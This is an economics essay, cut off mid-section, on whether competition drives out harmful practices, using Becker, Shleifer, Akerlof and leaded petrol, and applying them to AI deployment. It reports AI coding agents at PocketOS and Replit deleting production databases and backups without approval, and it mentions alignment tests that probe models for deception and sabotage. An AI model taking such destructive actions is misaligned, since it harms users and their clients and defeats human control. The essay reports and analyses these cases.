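# Do Competitive Markets Remove Harmful Practices? The Argument and the Case of Unsafe AI Deployment

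## What it means for a market to select for or against a practice

Market selection is the process by which profitable firms and methods survive and spread, while unprofitable ones disappear. Many people assume that a firm that cheats its customers or injures bystanders will eventually lose out to one that does neither. Economists disagree about when this happens. Some, drawing on Armen Alchian's account of survival through profit and Gary Becker's account of employers whose prejudice reduces their profits, expect competition to remove harmful conduct. Others expect it to spread any conduct that lowers a firm's costs but harms other people. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence (AI) companies, which can release a new system quickly or hold it back for more testing.

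A harmful practice, here, is a way of producing or selling that causes greater total losses to everyone, financial or otherwise, than an available alternative. Surgery kills some patients, but it is harmful in this sense only if another treatment would do the same good with smaller total losses, including deaths.

Harmful practices can be profitable because firms don't count all the costs they impose on the public. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), a primer for the International Monetary Fund, uses the standard example of pollution. A factory's owner counts wages and fuel, but not the neighbours' medical bills or the income lost when tourists stay away. Those costs fall on people who neither run the factory nor buy from it, and the price of the goods doesn't include them. Economists call them external costs. The internalised share is the fraction of the expected harm that the firm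 causing it pays for, through lost sales, damages, taxes or higher insurance premiums. If a factory does 1 million of damage a year and pays out 300,000 in claims, its internalised share is 30 percent.

### Firms that fail and firms that copy

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, described two ways that profit determines which practices survive. In one, firms that lose money close, and their methods disappear with them. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain how losses force firms to close. A firm that funds its operations from past profits runs out of money after enough bad years. If a firm depends on outside investors, they will not put in more money and may withdraw what they have already invested.

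The other route is copying, which can happen without any firm closing. Managers adopt whatever their successful competitors seem to have in common. Alchian thought this was a natural response to uncertainty, because a manager who cannot work out the best course can at least see which firms are making money.

Copying probably changes an industry faster than business failure does. A method can spread through an industry by copying in months, whereas a firm fails only when its money runs out. Copying is also less discriminating, because a copier sees only part of what it copies. It can usually find out a rival's launch date and sales, but not the chance that the rival's product will cause an accident.

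Either process can happen without anyone intending the result, and the result need not be good. Selection ranks firms against their actual competitors, so if every firm in an industry uses the same careless method, none of them loses ground by it. The ranking can also shift as prices change. In a model by Blume and Easley, inefficient firms drive out efficient ones for this reason. A claim that the market selects against a practice is therefore a claim about particular rivals under particular conditions.

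### A careful and a careless method

In an example with invented figures, a firm can make the same product in two ways and sell it at the same price. The careful method costs 10 million a year and harms nobody. The careless method costs 8 million a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that does 500 million of harm, so its expected harm is 5 million a year. The careless method is therefore a harmful practice by the definition above, because its expected cost to society is 13 million a year, compared with 10 million for the careful method.

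Whether it is the dearer method for the firm depends on the internalised share.

| Internalised share | Firm's expected yearly cost, careless method | Firm's yearly cost, careful method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 million | 10 million |
| 20% | 9 million | 10 million |
| 40% | 10 million | 10 million |
| 60% | 11 million | 10 million |
| 100% | 13 million | 10 million |

Below 40 percent the careless method is cheaper for the firm, and competition favours it. Above 40 percent competition favours care.

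The general condition is short. Write *s* for the internalised share, *H* for the expected yearly harm and *K* for what the firm gains each year by being careless. The careless practice survives if

*s* × *H* < *K*

or, put differently, if *s* is smaller than *K*/*H*. In the example *K* is 2 million and *H* is 5 million, hence the 40 percent.

The threshold falls when care becomes cheaper or the potential harm grows. If better tools cut the cost of the careful method to 9 million, *K* falls to 1 million and the firm needs to pay only 20 percent of the harm before care becomes the cheaper choice. If *K* keeps its original value but the accident would do 5 billion of harm instead of 500 million, the threshold drops to 4 percent. In theory, the worst harms should therefore be the easiest to deter, but a firm cannot pay more than it has, so the internalised share tends to shrink as the accident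 grows.

*K* also includes any profit from launching sooner. Suppose the careless firm launches before its rivals and earns an extra 2 million a year from this first-mover advantage. Then *K* is 4 million and the threshold rises to 80 percent, even if the extra profit comes entirely from sales taken from rivals and saves society nothing.

The condition uses averages, but firms fail or are copied because of the profits they actually make. Suppose a careless firm would have to pay for all the harm it caused. In 99 years out of 100 it has no accident, and its costs are still only 8 million. About nine in ten such firms would get through a decade without an accident, each ending it 20 million ahead of a careful competitor, and by then other firms may well have copied them. Insurance can speed up selection, because an insurer that knew the odds would charge at least 5 million every year, and the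 careless method would look expensive from the start. Without something like insurance, a market can take a very long time to select against a practice that rarely causes a disaster, even if the firm will eventually pay in full.

### The market for frontier AI

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse images and carry out tasks on a computer. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the US and DeepSeek in China. There are few of them because entry is expensive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They also found that a small number of models, mostly from the US and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education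 and other fields. At least 700 million people were using leading systems every week when they wrote.

The buyers are individuals, companies and public bodies (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019). Some use a chatbot directly. Others build their own products on a developer's model, so a shop's customer-service assistant may run on a model from a company the shopper has never dealt with. There can be several firms between the developer and the person who gets hurt.

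Deployment means making a system available for use, whether to the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff. A developer can do this unsafely by releasing a model before finishing the tests, or by leaving out the filters that block dangerous requests. It can also let an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) delete files without a person's approval. Or it can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, without checking what the model will do once users strip out its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published.

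Care costs money in each case. Askell and colleagues list selecting and cleaning training data, testing, researching social effects, accepting delays, and sometimes forgoing a lucrative product. In AI development, these costs correspond to the extra 2 million in the example.

### Who bears the harm

A single defect can hurt several kinds of people. Askell and colleagues mention Volkswagen's 2018 recall of over 8,000 vehicles for a possible brake fault, which endangered the people in the cars and pedestrians who had bought nothing from Volkswagen. How much of the harm the seller bears depends largely on whether it falls on the firm, a buyer who can see the risk, a buyer who cannot, or a third party.

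**The firm.** If an AI developer's own coding agent deletes its research files, the developer pays for every lost hour. The internalised share is 100 percent even without legal intervention, and in the example the careless method costs the firm 13 million. The firm can still misjudge the risk. Askell and colleagues warn that the inner workings of AI models are hard to interpret, so a developer may be over-confident about a system and spend too little on making it safe.

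Suppose customers bear the whole expected harm of 5 million and know about it. They will pay 5 million less for the careless product. The firm saves 2 million on production but loses 5 million in revenue, so it would earn 3 million more by switching to the careful product.

A coding agent that deletes its customer's files comes closest to this class, because the customers are often software companies. Live Science, in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, reported one such case from April 2026, based on the account of Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The company was using Cursor, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted PocketOS's working database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single command to the company's cloud provider, Railway.

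PocketOS could have known that such things happen. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported a user's account that an agent from Replit, another maker of programming tools, had wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on all changes. A buyer who reads such news can keep backups elsewhere, restrict what the agent may do, or pay less for it. But even a professional buyer who knows that an agent can delete a database doesn't know how often it will, and so sees only part of the risk.

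Customers who cannot see the risk do not know about the 5 million, so they will pay the same price for either product. The careless firm keeps its 2 million until accidents become public and buyers leave, or until a court or regulator steps in.

People who ask a chatbot for medical advice often can't tell when the advice is bad, because they usually ask when they don't know the answer. Published test scores may be little help. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. In another study they cite, models with strong test results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Even a hospital's purchasing department could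 probably not have detected these problems from the scores, and a patient at home has little chance of doing so.

When the harm falls on someone outside the sale, informing buyers better does not solve the problem and can make it worse. A person who uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a former partner wants the output that does the damage, so they will prefer the product with the weaker filter. Bengio and colleagues use non-consensual intimate imagery as their example of a market failure because the victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the product.

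In principle, the victims could pay the firm to be careful. In the example, they would gain from any deal that cost them less than 5 million a year, and the firm would accept anything above 2 million. Helbling traces this idea and the conditions it requires to the economist Ronald Coase. Those conditions include clear legal rights, low bargaining costs and good information on both sides. But people who do not yet know they will be victims cannot bargain with every company whose product might be used against them.

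Suppose that an AI agent, while carrying out a task for its developer, breaks into the computers of an unrelated company. That company is also a third party, but unlike the person in the pictures, it can afford lawyers and can probably put a figure on its losses. The internalised share may therefore be much higher, if the company can trace the attack to its source and a court agrees on who is responsible. Bengio and colleagues regard both as uncertain for AI, since responsibility may be spread over the model's developer, the company that built the application, the company that deployed it and the user.

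Most accidents harm both the buyer and people outside the sale. After a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* that the disruption lasted over 30 hours and effectively halted business for some of the company's clients, although PocketOS eventually got its data back. Those clients, which are rental businesses, had not bought the coding agent, so their losses were external to that sale. Computing, in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, also faulted Railway for allowing the command to wipe the backups.

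The 40 percent threshold applies to such a mixture as a whole. If 30 percent of the expected harm in the example fell on buyers who foresaw it and paid less because of it, and the other 70 percent fell on strangers who recovered nothing, the internalised share would be 30 percent and the careless method would survive. Damages covering one seventh of the strangers' losses would raise the share to 40 percent, where the firm would gain nothing from carelessness.

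## The case that competition removes harmful practices

In the earlier example, the careless method saved the firm 2 million a year, so competition favoured it until the firm paid at least 40 percent of the harm. Other harmful practices lose the firm money. An employer who turns away good workers out of prejudice, for example, harms them and also raises his own wage bill. In the notation above, *K* is negative, so the practice is unprofitable even if the firm pays for none of the harm. The argument that competition removes harmful practices is strongest in such cases, and weaker where sellers can save money by cheating their customers.

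### Survival without good intentions

Alchian argued that a firm stays in business if it makes a profit, however it made the profit, so his argument does not require managers to be rational or decent. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving. An observer might think their drivers had planned well, though they were only lucky. If someone moved the petrol stations to another road, different cars would keep going, even though no driver had changed his route.

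This lets an economist predict how an industry will react to a change in costs without knowing what its managers think. Suppose wages rise and every manager says he doesn't adjust staff numbers in response. Firms that happen to use less labour will still have lower costs than the rest, so more of them will survive and the industry's average use of labour will fall. Harmful practices should decline in the same way if courts award larger damages, because firms that already happen to be careful gain an advantage even if their managers never think about the courts.

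In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman (1953) made the stronger claim that a firm behaving as if it were maximising its returns will prosper and expand, whether its managers act from habit, by chance or for any other reason. He argued that other firms will lose resources and can survive only if someone outside keeps supplying more. Blume and Easley quote a similar view from Stephen Enke, who wrote in 1951 that active competition would eventually leave only firms that were doing as well as they could, or nearly so.

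Alchian made a weaker claim, because a firm competes only with its actual rivals. Friedman and Enke would expect even a wasteful practice that every firm shares to disappear eventually, but that depends on someone trying the alternative.

### Becker's prejudiced employer

Gary Becker applied this reasoning to discrimination in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). Suppose, with invented figures, that men and women do a job equally well, but men earn 40,000 a year and women earn 36,000. An employer who cares only about money hires 100 women and pays them 3.6 million a year.

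Becker treated prejudice as an extra cost that the employer feels but doesn't pay. A prejudiced employer acts as if a woman cost her wage plus some amount *d*. If women earn 36,000 and men earn 40,000 for the same work, an employer whose *d* is 3,000 still hires women, because each seems to cost 39,000. If his *d* is 6,000, each woman seems to cost 42,000, so he hires men instead. He then pays 100 men 4 million for work that his competitor gets for 3.6 million.

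A prejudiced employer with little competition can pay the extra 400,000 out of high profits indefinitely. Where competition is strong, unprejudiced firms expand and prices fall towards those firms' costs. The prejudiced employer then makes a loss, and has to change his hiring, close, or cover the loss from his savings. The expanding firms also compete to hire women, which raises women's wages and narrows the gap with men's.

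The pay gap may close before the all-male firms disappear. Once men and women are paid the same, an employer who hires only men loses no money by doing so. Becker's mechanism is therefore better at removing unequal pay than at removing segregation. It also depends on who is prejudiced. If customers will pay more to be served by men, competition favors firms that hire men.

### Testing the prediction

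If Becker was right, prejudiced firms should close sooner than others. Weber and Zulehner (2009), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, tested this on firms founded in Austria between 1978 and 2006, using records that link firms to their employees. They treated a low share of women in a firm's first year, relative to its industry's average, as a sign of prejudice. The quarter of firms with the lowest shares closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a median share. Firms with the highest shares lasted no longer than those in the middle, so only a strong preference for men seems to have made firms close sooner.

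Legal pressure is an unlikely explanation. Weber and Zulehner report that no Austrian law restricted private employers' hiring by sex, and bans on women working night shifts remained until 2002. But a low share of women is an imperfect sign of prejudice. A firm with four employees can be all male by chance, and a badly run firm may recruit from a narrow circle of acquaintances and also fail early. Weber and Zulehner allowed for other differences between workforces and checked whether the link was stronger in larger firms, where chance matters less.

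Some firms changed instead of closing. Among the survivors, those that started with few women increased their share of women the most over the first five years. Even so, Weber and Zulehner do not expect competition to end discrimination. In their model, new founders with the same range of prejudices keep entering the market, and each needs time to learn what prejudice costs.

Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, studied what happened when competition increased in a protected industry. Until the 1970s, only twelve US states let banks open branches anywhere in the state. The others lifted their restrictions at different times over the next 25 years, so Black and Strahan could compare bank employees' pay with pay in other industries, in states that had and had not deregulated. After deregulation, men's wages in banking fell by about 12 percent and women's by only 3 percent.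 Black (1999), in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*, reports that women's share of managerial posts also rose by about 4 percentage points.

Banks protected from competition had apparently shared their high profits with their staff, mostly the men. This fits Becker's theory if the banks were favouring men at their own expense. Alternatively, men might have been better at bargaining for a share of the profits, in which case their pay would have fallen further than women's even without prejudice. That explanation fits the rise in women managers less well.

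With Elizabeth Brainerd, Black ran a similar test on manufacturing from 1977 to 1994. Imports should reduce discrimination in industries that a few firms dominate, but not in industries where competition had already removed it. After allowing for differences in age, education and race, they found that a 10-point rise in the share of imports narrowed the pay gap between men and women by about 6.6 percent in the concentrated industries, relative to the competitive ones. Yet trade as a whole lowered women's wages relative to men's, and the fall in discrimination offset only part of that loss.

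Bank deregulation also affected employers outside banking, because it made credit easier to get. *Bank deregulation and racial inequality in America* (Levine, Levkov and Rubinstein, 2013) found that deregulation raised Black workers' relative wages by helping new firms to enter, as Becker would predict. But Popov and Zaharia (2017) found that it drew women into work by increasing the demand for labour. A firm that urgently needs staff may hire people it used to turn away, even if no prejudiced rival has closed. The Austrian study is better evidence for Becker's mechanism because it tracks which firms closed.

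### Segregated streetcars

Sometimes the law imposes a harmful practice that firms would rather avoid. Jennifer Roback (1986), in *The Political Economy of Segregation*, examined streetcars in southern US cities around 1900. She found that segregation was rare before the law required it, and that companies often resisted the laws. Separate seating was expensive because a company had to run extra cars or leave seats empty in one section while people stood in the other, and its conductors had to police the passengers. Black passengers also boycotted segregated lines.

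The streetcar case is better evidence for the effect of the profit motive than for the effect of competition, because a streetcar company often had no rival on its route. The companies also did not need to object to segregation in principle. If white passengers had been willing to pay enough extra for segregation, the same profit motive would have led the companies to provide it.

### Repeat customers

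Cheating on quality, by contrast, saves the seller money. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that sellers keep promises no court enforces because buyers pay them a premium, a price above the cost of making a high-quality product. A seller who cheats saves money at first, but loses the premium on all future sales once buyers use the product, discover its poor quality and stop buying.

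Suppose an honest seller earns a premium of *P* a year, cheating saves *K* a year, and the interest rate is *r*. If buyers find out after one year, the cheat gains *K* once and gives up *P* in every later year, which is worth *P*/*r* today. Honesty pays if

*P* ≥ *r* × *K*

With the 2 million saving from the earlier example and an interest rate of 10 percent, a premium of 200,000 a year is enough.

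It takes a much larger premium if buyers are slow to find out. Let *q* be the chance each year that they do. The condition becomes

*P* ≥ *r* × *K* / *q*

| Chance per year that buyers find out | Yearly premium needed to keep the seller honest |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 million |
| 50% | 0.4 million |
| 10% | 2 million |
| 1% | 20 million |

The last row shows the careless firm from the earlier example, assuming its buyers learn of the danger only through an accident with a 1 percent chance of happening each year. To give the firm enough reason to be careful, buyers would have to pay 30 million a year for a product that costs 10 million to make carefully. The prospect of repeat sales can therefore give the maker of a coding tool a much stronger reason to be careful when the tool fails every week than when it fails disastrously once in a century.

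Klein and Leffler argued that buyers would distrust a competitor who undercut the premium with a very low price, because a seller who earns no premium has nothing to lose by cheating. Sellers instead compete for the premium by spending on brand names, advertising and other assets that become worthless if they lose their reputation. The mechanism works only if prices stay above the cost of production, so a price war can stop it from working. It also protects people who never buy the product only if buyers are willing to leave a seller on their behalf.

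### Objections from selection theory

Sidney Winter objected in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) that profit can spread a good method only if firms keep using it. Suppose a company avoids an accident because a late contractor delays its launch. It may use its profits to expand, and then rush the next launch.

Alchian had suggested that copying plays the role of heredity, and new methods the role of mutations. Winter and Richard Nelson later developed a fuller answer, in which firms run on routines that staff repeat from year to year. Blume and Easley explain that in one of Nelson and Winter's models, where prices are fixed and every firm has the same technology, firms that maximise profit have the most to reinvest and come to dominate. A written testing procedure can spread in this way, but an executive's one-off decision to hold back a product probably can't.

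Even a long record of success may be luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss catches up. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Someone who saw only those pairs might mistake the leaders' luck for skill.

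Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, argue that firms that maximise profit may even be the ones that disappear. In their model, a firm's income is uncertain, and its owner decides how much to pay out and how much to keep in reserve. The firm fails when the reserve runs out. Each addition to the reserve brings in less than the last, so an owner who maximises profit, meaning the value of the stream of payments, lets the reserve grow to a certain level and pays out everything above it. A run of losses eventually uses up this reserve. An owner who takes out less than the firm earns on average has some chance of staying in business for ever. If new firms are varied enough, almost none of those that survive after a long time will have been maximising profit.

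Dutta and Radner considered several replies. Investors could rescue a failing firm, but if each rescue costs more than the last, they will eventually refuse. Competitors could copy the most productive firm, but that restores Friedman's conclusion only if they can do so instantly and in unlimited numbers. The threat of a takeover might stop owners from hoarding cash, but it is less effective when takeovers are expensive.

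This weakens Friedman's claim more than Alchian's, because a firm that keeps losing money still fails eventually. But one with a large reserve can pay for a prejudiced hiring policy or an expensive safety team for years before it does.

Competition might at least move money towards investors who judge risks correctly. Blume and Easley found that it does if investors can bet on every possible event and are equally patient. Someone who overestimates the chance of an event then spends too much on claims that pay out if it happens, and over time loses wealth to people who judged better. Investors' willingness to take risks doesn't affect who survives.

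If some bets are unavailable, well-informed investors can end up with a smaller share of total wealth. When optimists push up the price of an asset, for example, a better-informed investor may sensibly save less and spend more now, which shrinks his share. The market for AI risk looks similar, because an investor who expects a particular developer's model to cause a disaster has few ways to profit from being right.

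### Competition towards safer AI models

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has already made AI models safer. Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Rinehart thinks the pressure to release new models has given developers strong reasons to build better tools for finding and correcting bad behaviour. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery, after which a third model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that such tools gave the company its first alignment measure to optimise. Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as models became more capable.

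He also takes a more general argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Nobody knows in advance which precautions will work, so society has to find out by building things, testing them and correcting mistakes. A developer that stopped because the next step might be dangerous would not learn how to manage the danger.

The fall in scores while developers were competing doesn't show that competition caused it. Rinehart makes an exception of xAI, which was competing in the same market. Developers may also have acted because they worried about regulation or employed people who cared about safety for its own sake. Once developers train their models to do well on a measure, the score can improve faster than the behaviour it represents. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue as models become more capable.

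Anthropic argues for a related "race to the top", in which a leading developer that wins customers by being visibly careful forces its rivals to become more careful too. This is the kind of copying Alchian described, and it should work best for precautions that outsiders can see, such as published safety policies. It can still be slow. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and Meta published a comparable one 17 months later.

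Critics object that even if most developers improve, the least careful one can do great harm by itself. Becker's mechanism could work slowly without allowing great harm, because an Austrian firm that avoided hiring women did limited damage before it failed. But a developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can do lasting damage in a day, and the weights will remain available even if the developer later goes bankrupt.

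### A model of safety investment

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, offers a more exact version of the optimistic argument. In this model, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. An agency loses reputation or pays a fine when its chatbot gives bad legal advice. The supplier first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over fees. Each agency can add training of its own before they all compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

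a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the supplier uses and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The parameter *b* determines how much accidents cost the agency, and *β* determines how quickly training reduces them. The exponent *ρ* is less than 1 because the supplier's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

Competition leads the agencies to do more safety training than would maximise their combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. If all the agencies acted together, they would gain nothing by moving customers from one to another, so they would spend less on training. But more competition leaves each agency with fewer sales, which makes any improvement less profitable.

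The table shows the total safety training behind each chatbot, calculated with Tsoy's formulas for agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and with *β* equal to 1. It assumes that the agencies still do some safety training of their own. The joint-profit level for two agencies is set at 100.

| Number of agencies | Level under competition | Level that maximises joint profit | Level best for firms and customers together |
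|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 115 | 100 | 132 |
| 5 | 95 | 63 | 99 |

In both rows, competing agencies do more than they would if they acted together. Yet chatbots get less safety training with five agencies than with two. The last column includes customers' gains from the service but not the harm accidents do to them. Competing agencies fall short of that column's values here, but they would exceed them if there were enough agencies and their services were closer substitutes.

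The supplier has a weaker incentive to make its model safe. It loses nothing directly when a chatbot causes an accident, and gains from safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model. Bargaining gives it only part of that benefit, so it may do too little safety training. If the agencies add their own training, they make up the difference, but each pays separately for work the supplier could have done once for all of them. If they add none, the supplier's training determines how safe every chatbot is.

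Tsoy also examines minimum standards, assuming perfect enforcement. A standard for the agencies has no effect if they already meet it. Otherwise it makes them do more, and the supplier does not cut back in response. If the standard applies to the supplier instead, the agencies may reduce their own training, but never by enough to lower the total. Very strict standards reduce profits so much that agencies may stop using the model or the supplier may leave the market. Shifting some of the agencies' existing liability to the supplier would not affect safety, because the supplier would recover the cost through higher fees.

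These results concern ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The main model has only one supplier and no reward for launching first, so it doesn't describe a race between frontier developers. Harm to outsiders affects a firm's decisions only if it leads to a fine or damages the firm's reputation. In the example above, an agency that pays for a quarter of the harm aims for half as much safety training as one that pays for all of it, and an agency that pays for none adds no training of its own.

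## The case that competition spreads harm when someone else pays

In Alchian's account, a method spreads because it makes money, and a firm's profits leave out any cost that other people bear. A method that saves a firm money by harming strangers should therefore spread just as fast as one that saves the same amount by using less fuel.

The general argument comes from the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Investors put their money wherever it earns them most. That is best for society only if their earnings reflect all the effects of the investment, and Pigou thought they often don't. One of his examples was factory smoke, which damaged buildings and vegetables in large towns and made people spend more on laundry, cleaning and lighting. Pigou found this problem even under what he called simple competition, so his argument doesn't depend on monopoly or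 fraud.

A contract can sometimes make the person who causes a harm pay for it. A farmer near the end of his lease may exhaust the soil, but the landlord can write a penalty into the lease. People who live downwind of a factory have no contract with it, so they cannot impose such a penalty. Pigou did not treat every loss as a social cost. When a better machine brings prices down, the owners of old machines lose money, but buyers gain as much as the owners lose.

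Carelessness can also lower prices. Suppose all the firms in the earlier example start with the careful method and earn just enough to cover its cost of 10 million a year. One switches to the careless method, pays for none of the harm and makes 2 million a year more. Others copy it, and they undercut each other until each firm's revenue falls to 8 million a year. The careless firms then make no more profit than they did at the start, but any firm that stays careful loses 2 million a year. For each careless firm, customers save 2 million a year and outsiders lose an expected 5 million.

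### Owners who would rather not do harm

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, considered owners who value ethical conduct and assumed that it is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as their incomes rise. When some firms cut their costs through a practice that many people think is wrong, they lower their prices, and other owners earn less. Those owners then spend less on ethical conduct, so the practice spreads even if nobody becomes greedier.

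His main example is child labour. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shoemaker earns 40,000 a year employing only adults and could earn 70,000 by employing children. He would give up as much as half of his possible income to avoid employing children. Refusing costs him 30,000, which is below his limit of 35,000, so he refuses. His competitors then hire children and cut their prices until the whole saving has gone to customers. Now he can earn 10,000 with adults or 40,000 with children. Refusing still costs 30,000, but his limit has fallen to 20,000, so he hires children. He again earns 40,000, and his values haven't changed. An owner who had earned less than 30,000 at the start would have had to hire children or close.

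Shleifer notes how close this is to Becker's theory. In both cases, competition makes it harder to afford the extra cost of acting on a preference, whether it is the employer's prejudice or the shoemaker's conscience.

Whether competition spreads a harmful practice depends on whether the practice saves firms money, and some bribes do. An importer who bribes a customs officer to charge a lower tariff can undercut honest importers, and neither he nor the officer has any reason to report it. But if an official demands a bribe for a permit to which the firm is already entitled, the firm's costs go up and it has a reason to complain. Shleifer therefore expects competition between firms to spread bribes that lower their costs, at the public's expense, but not bribes that raise them.

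He was writing about conduct that people condemn, but such conduct is not always harmful in the sense used here. Sending children to work, for example, may leave a family better off if the alternative is hunger.

Shleifer doubted that public opinion would soon correct the problem. Shoppers may eventually pay more for shoes made by adults, but a subcontractor who waits for them will probably go out of business first. Protests work better against a company like Nike, whose brand earns it extra profit, than against one that barely breaks even. A government can ban child labor, but if it enforces the ban weakly, firms will keep using the cheaper method.

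### The reply from rising incomes

Even so, Shleifer concluded that competition probably improves conduct in the long run. It drives innovation and growth, and richer societies will pay more for ethical conduct, through law enforcement and what people buy. He also cited Benjamin Friedman's work on how people become less tribal in their moral views as they grow richer.

For this to work, people who gain from competition have to spend some of the gain on stopping the harm. Customers gain from cheaper shoes, but to spend that gain on ending child labor, they need to know which shoes children made and care about children they will never meet. Even a shopper who cares may not pay extra, because one pair of shoes hardly affects how many children work. Much of the task of stopping the harm therefore falls to governments.

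Consumer choice can support ethical firms without ending the harm. *Abstinence from Child Labor and Profit Seeking*, by Davies, models two firms that compete on price for customers who differ in how much they value goods made without child labour. In the model, both firms make more profit if one abstains from child labour and the other doesn't. This could explain why companies that avoid child labour don't support banning imports from competitors that use it.

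Pressure from rich countries can even make a poor country less likely to ban child labour. Doepke and Zilibotti modelled international standards that keep children out of a poor country's export industries but not out of firms that supply its home market. They found that such standards generally reduce workers' support for a full ban, because unskilled adults already face less competition from children.

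Growth also takes decades. The reply therefore works only for harms that a society can survive and still correct once it is richer.

### When buyers cannot see quality

Competition can also drive out good products when buyers are the ones harmed. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained this with used cars. Owners know how good their cars are but buyers do not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price, and owners of good cars may prefer to keep them.

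In his model, this can stop all trade. Suppose the cars are worth between nothing and 2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than 1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is worth 500 to its owner and 750 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1,000. If the price drops to 750, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average car left is worth only about 560 to a buyer. At any price *p*, buyers value the average car on offer at only three quarters of *p*, so no one sells a car, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

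Akerlof chose cars as an easy example to picture, not a realistic one. His more general point is that when buyers judge by the average, a seller who improves quality shares the reward with every other seller. Suppose ten firms use the careless method from the earlier example, and their customers bear all the harm. Customers know the average danger but not which firm is careful. If one firm becomes careful, the average expected harm falls from 5 million to 4.5 million, so each of the ten firms can charge 0.5 million more. The careful firm has spent 2 million to gain 0.5 million. If there were only two firms, it would gain 2.5 million, which is more than it spent.

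Dishonest sellers harm more than the customers they cheat, because they also drive away honest trade. Akerlof describes Indian markets where sellers added stones of the same colour and shape as the grains to rice, so that housewives had to pick them out by hand. The remedies he lists include guarantees, which make the seller bear the risk, and brand names, which let dissatisfied customers retaliate by buying less, much as in Klein and Leffler's argument. He also lists licences, which show buyers that someone has checked a doctor or lawyer.

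Good sellers may also be able to prove their quality. Lecture notes from MIT describe a "full disclosure principle" that is roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result. The best sellers disclose their quality first, then the next best, because buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Disclosure works this way only if sellers can prove their claims. An AI developer can show in an afternoon that its model writes good code, but not that the model has no chance of causing a rare disaster.

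### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Ford was the leading American carmaker, and General Motors (GM) hoped to overtake it with more powerful cars. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) explains that these cars needed a fuel that did not "knock", or ignite too early in the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at GM found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to the fuel prevented knocking.

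GM had alternatives to lead. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, reports that petrol with 10 to 20 percent alcohol worked as well, and that about two dozen other industrial countries used alcohol this way. Oil companies also sold blends with benzene. But the lead needed to treat a gallon cost a penny, and in 1923 Midgley estimated that leaded petrol could take a fifth of the market and earn about $36 million a year. Irénée du Pont, whose company had agreed to make the additive, urged his technical director to hurry, because each day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors.

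In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from leaded petrol would probably linger in busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked du Pont's company about the risk, Midgley replied that it had been seriously considered but that nobody had run any experiments. The fuel went on sale in February 1923.

The first known victims were workers who made the additive. In October 1924, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, five of the 49 workers died and 35 others became seriously ill. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* reports that at least 17 workers died across all the plants. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned sales of the fuel. Midgley answered that over 10,000 filling stations and garages had handled it for more than a year with no reports of harm.

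GM and Standard Oil had set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive. At a government conference in May 1925, Ethyl's Frank Howard called it an "apparent gift of God". Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, dismissed the alternatives as impractical for the large volume of ordinary petrol. But four months later, according to Kovarik, Howard wrote to Kettering that benzene blends prevented knock at least as well as leaded petrol.

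Emery Hayhurst, a public health official who also consulted for Ethyl, argued that 27 months of use should have been long enough to reveal any poisonings. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, expected the harm to build up so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

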